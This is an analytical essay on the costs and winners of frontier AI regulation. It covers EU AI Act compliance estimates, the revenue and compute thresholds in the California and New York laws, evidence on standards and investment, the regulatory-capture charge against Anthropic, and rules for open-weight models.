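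The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) supports the assumption that the cost of compliance is nearly fixed. It estimated what a draft of the AI Act would cost developers of general-purpose models. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cost about €61 million to build and €824,000 to bring into line with the draft. One trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about €2 billion to build, 33 times as much, but €1.4 million to bring into line, only 1.7 times as much.

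Even for the smaller model, though, compliance came to 1.34 per cent of the total investment. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it based its figures on rough assumptions, such as five extra staff for three months. But training is so expensive that the figures would have to be far too low for compliance to be a large share of the investment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts current frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027. Compliance costs on this scale cannot be the main reason there are so few frontier developers.

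Fixed costs matter more to a small company that sells software for hiring or lending. Germany's statistical office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. For a company with annual revenue of $2 million, the initial cost would be 30 per cent of a year's revenue. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an older estimate that complying with the Act could be up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system.

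These are all forecasts, and such forecasts can be badly wrong. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed for developers of advanced models. Officials expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it, or 333 hours each. At about $100 an hour for a lawyer, that is about $33,500 per company. The head of a payments company estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500, or 17 to 24 times as much.

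### How thresholds change the result

Legislators can exempt small companies from the rules. California and New York both define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A large frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* specifies that affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company cannot avoid the rules by training its models in a small subsidiary. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither law is aimed at small developers.

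With this exemption, the $50 million company in the example no longer pays the $5 million, and the heaviest relative burden falls on a company just above the threshold. If that company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in sales to recover the $5 million. a16z complains in *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that a company with few employees, which reached sales at an annual rate of $500 million after about 15 months, would be put in the same category as Google. That is a fair criticism of the category, but a cost of 1 per cent of sales is unlikely to ruin a company growing that fast.

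A revenue threshold has a different weakness, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers spending more than $100 million a year on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A startup that spent $150 million on computing and sold $20 million of services would have been covered, but its low revenue exempts it from the heaviest duties under the final law. The change benefits the startup and removes some protection from the people its model might harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between what should trigger scrutiny and what officials can measure.

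The EU's extra duties for models with "systemic risk" depend mainly on computing power. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure, and developers with low revenue are not exempt. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it. a16z calls any fixed number "a time bomb". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

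Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. This looks like the kind of bargaining over the division of gains that Knight describes. But Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, also supported a revision, so the change that suited French and German companies may also have been technically sensible.

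*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead proposes a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering models whose general capabilities are no more than a year behind the best. But a developer might not know before training whether its model will qualify. California's Department of Technology has to consider both this problem and whether outsiders can check who is covered in recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

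### Measured effects on investment

Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, measured how companies' investment changed after international bodies published AI standards. Successful companies may both invest more and lobby for more standards, so a simple comparison would mislead. Canayaz and Wang therefore looked for something that changed the number of standards but was unrelated to companies' plans.

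Canayaz and Wang used the rotating seats on the United Nations Security Council to estimate how standards affected companies based in the United States, Britain and France between 2017 and 2022. Earlier research had found that American aid to a country rises by 59 per cent when it takes one of these seats. Canayaz and Wang reasoned that such countries also become more cooperative in standards committees run by one of the three countries, and that these committees then publish more standards.

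Their results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies. When the number of standards from American-run committees rose by one standard deviation, research spending at the average American company rose by 0.24 compared with companies in other countries that ran committees. The subject of the standards made a large difference:

| One standard deviation more standards on | Change in investment, in standard deviations |
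|---|---|
| **Machine learning** | Capital spending up 0.22 |
| **Data exchange** | Research spending up 0.12 |
| **Privacy** | Research spending down 0.61 |

Canayaz and Wang conclude that countries use committee leadership to favour their own companies. This supports Knight's theory, but they compare companies in different countries, so the gap they find could mean either that everyone gained and American companies gained more, or that foreign companies lost.

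The fall in research after privacy standards does not show that the public lost, because some of the cancelled projects might have used personal data in ways that people would have refused if asked. In a footnote, Canayaz and Wang add that younger companies benefited more than older ones, contrary to the usual view that rules hurt newcomers, but they do not print the results.

The study provides moderately good evidence that technical standards can encourage investment, but weak evidence about frontier AI. It defines AI standards very broadly, and more than half of the 5,456 it counts since 1972 came from two committees, one on industrial data and one on encoding pictures and sound. Its data also end before ISO published ISO/IEC 42001.

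More recent evidence on market entry is about the effect of AI itself rather than the rules. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined all newly registered companies in China between 2021 and 2024 and found that generative AI mainly encouraged small companies to enter. AI can therefore make it easier to start a business even while the cost of training a frontier model rises. If many small companies appear after a new AI law, the law may have contributed little to the increase.

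### Group by group

In the table, evidence is strong if it is a measured result, moderate if it is a legal duty or a documented payment, and weak if it is a forecast or an inference. The evidence is not strong for any group.

| Group | Baseline | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large frontier developers** | No binding rules | Small compliance cost, exposure to fines, possible advantage over rivals | Moderate on duties, weak on advantage |
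| **Smaller developers** | The same rules without exemptions | Gain from exemptions | Moderate |
| **Makers of open-weight models** | No rules on release | Lose if they must control models after release | Weak |
| **Business users** | No binding rules | Better information, possibly fewer or dearer models | Weak |
| **Auditors and consultancies** | Voluntary audits only | More paid work | Moderate |
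| **Governments** | Voluntary cooperation | More information and power, higher costs | Moderate |
| **People exposed to harm** | No binding rules | Less danger if the rules work | Weak |

The EU's fines could matter much more to a large developer than paperwork, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that officials prefer to resolve problems by talking to developers first. Most large developers signed the Code of Practice and so accepted some cost, perhaps to avoid a larger one.

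Smaller developers have also won concessions in Europe. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission proposed extending small companies' simpler paperwork and gentler penalties to somewhat larger ones. Companies that sell high-risk systems gained more time than the original Act gave them, but Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry finds the wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so frontier developers gained less from it.

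According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the California and New York laws impose duties only on model developers. Business users could still lose a great deal if a rule keeps a useful model off the market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that competition may leave most of AI's economic value with users. Suppose a business pays 3 for a model that is worth 10 to it and costs the developer 2 to provide. If a rule blocks the model, the business loses 7 and the developer loses 1.

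Auditors gain most directly, because Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire them from 2028. They have a reason to want a low threshold, since it would cover more companies. At $2 million per annual audit, ten companies would bring in $20 million a year and a hundred would bring in $200 million. Consultancies can also sell advice on standards they helped to write. Corporate Europe Observatory found several people from both Deloitte and Ernst & Young on JTC 21, but this does not show that they made the standards more complicated.

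Governments gain information that developers used to share only if they wished, but they have to pay to use it. A California Legislature analysis expected SB 53 to create unknown but potentially significant costs for enforcing its whistleblower protections and running a planned public computing cloud. Governments without leading developers also worry about losing access to foreign models. Kahn reports that Britain is studying what it would lose without American models, after the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model in June.

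People exposed to harm gain some protection on paper. SB 53 requires reports of serious incidents and protects employees who report dangers, as another California Legislature analysis explains. In Europe, the amendment to the AI Act that postponed protection for job applicants also added a ban on AI tools that make nude images of people without their consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that the amendment passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

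It will be hard to find out whether such rules prevent catastrophes. Suppose a rule halves the chance of one, from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would then be 90 per cent with the rule and 82 per cent without it, so we would learn very little about whether the rule works from a decade without one. More common harms, such as biased hiring, should be easier to measure. But Shrishak warns that a company can follow every step in a standard and still cause these harms.

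### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for state laws that were hurting startups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of “regulatory capture”*. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn summarises it as the claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and so gets rid of startups and open models.

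The argument holds only if Anthropic seeks the rules, the rules burden its rivals more than itself, and the rivals lose business as a result. Anthropic has openly supported regulation. But the revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws undermine the second condition, because a startup that competes with Anthropic usually has fewer duties than Anthropic does. Amodei makes the same point, saying that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones.

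Testing before release would be a more serious burden on startups. Sacks calls a federal regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers, and predicts long queues. A 30-day wait would cost a startup $20 million if it spends that much each month and has no other product, which is four times the compliance cost in the earlier example. An established developer could keep selling its existing models. Exempting small companies would solve this problem too, but it would allow some dangerous models to be released untested. The waiting period in Amodei's later proposal for a federal law raises the same problem, though a rule limited to the leading developers would mostly slow Anthropic and its largest rivals.

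Defenders of regulation point out that companies also accept rules that cost them money. Their acceptance is weak evidence of good motives, because a company may be willing to pay $5 million if the rule hurts its rivals more. Acceptance is better evidence when the rule spares those rivals, as the state laws do.

The public may also gain from a rule that helps a large company. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, where large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow but diners are still better off with the rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, so safety rules and competition can go together. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, where a newcomer needs hundreds of millions of dollars before it has anything to inspect.

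Having no rule also benefits some groups, such as developers that skip expensive tests and their investors. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. a16z has money in the startups it wants to protect. Opponents of regulation therefore have no better claim than Anthropic to be disinterested.

So far, the charge is a weak explanation of the state laws. It would be stronger if Anthropic opposed exemptions for small rivals, or if startups closed because of duties that benefited Anthropic. It remains a reasonable worry about a future regulator with power over model releases.

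### Rules on open-weight models

The charge is most plausible for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. European rules partly favour these developers. The think tank interface explains that the Code of Practice makes some exceptions for open-source models to its basic transparency and copyright duties. Models with systemic risk face further duties.

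The American definitions create a problem for companies that build on someone else's open model. California counts the computing power used in the original training run as well as in later changes. According to a16z, a startup often cannot find out how much the original developer used, so it may not know whether it has become a frontier developer. Low revenue would still exempt it from the heaviest duties.

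Even a neutral safety test would be harder on open-weight developers. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter on its own servers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The heavier burden therefore reflects a difference in risk and does not show that incumbents wrote the test to hurt their rivals.

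Incumbents could still profit from a rule that removes open-weight models. Suppose a business would pay $10 for a task if only closed models existed, but pays $6 because a free open-weight model keeps the price down. Removing the open model moves $4 per task from the business to the closed model's developer. If the open model also causes strangers an average of $1 of harm per task, the rule costs users more than it saves strangers, but if the harm is $5, strangers gain more than users lose. The developer gains $4 in both cases, so we can't judge from its profit whether the rule is justified.

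The result also depends on what is available abroad. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Chinese model beat leading American ones on several benchmarks in July, which Sacks took as a reason to regulate less. a16z likewise argues that criminals can get powerful open models from other countries. If equally capable Chinese weights are public, a rule that restricts only American releases does little for safety. It mainly hurts American open-weight developers, and closed incumbents gain little because the Chinese competition remains. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would help the incumbents more, but it would not stop criminals from downloading the models.

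This argument fails for a model that would be the first to make some dangerous task easy. Holding back its weights for a year could give hospitals or software companies time to prepare, even if a foreign developer later published something similar. A rule requiring that delay could protect both the public and the incumbents. It would be easier to defend against the charge of capture if it applied to a specific dangerous ability, whoever built the model, and ended once the weights of an equally capable model were freely available. Amodei favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. His company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models, so the details of those rules would matter more than his assurance.
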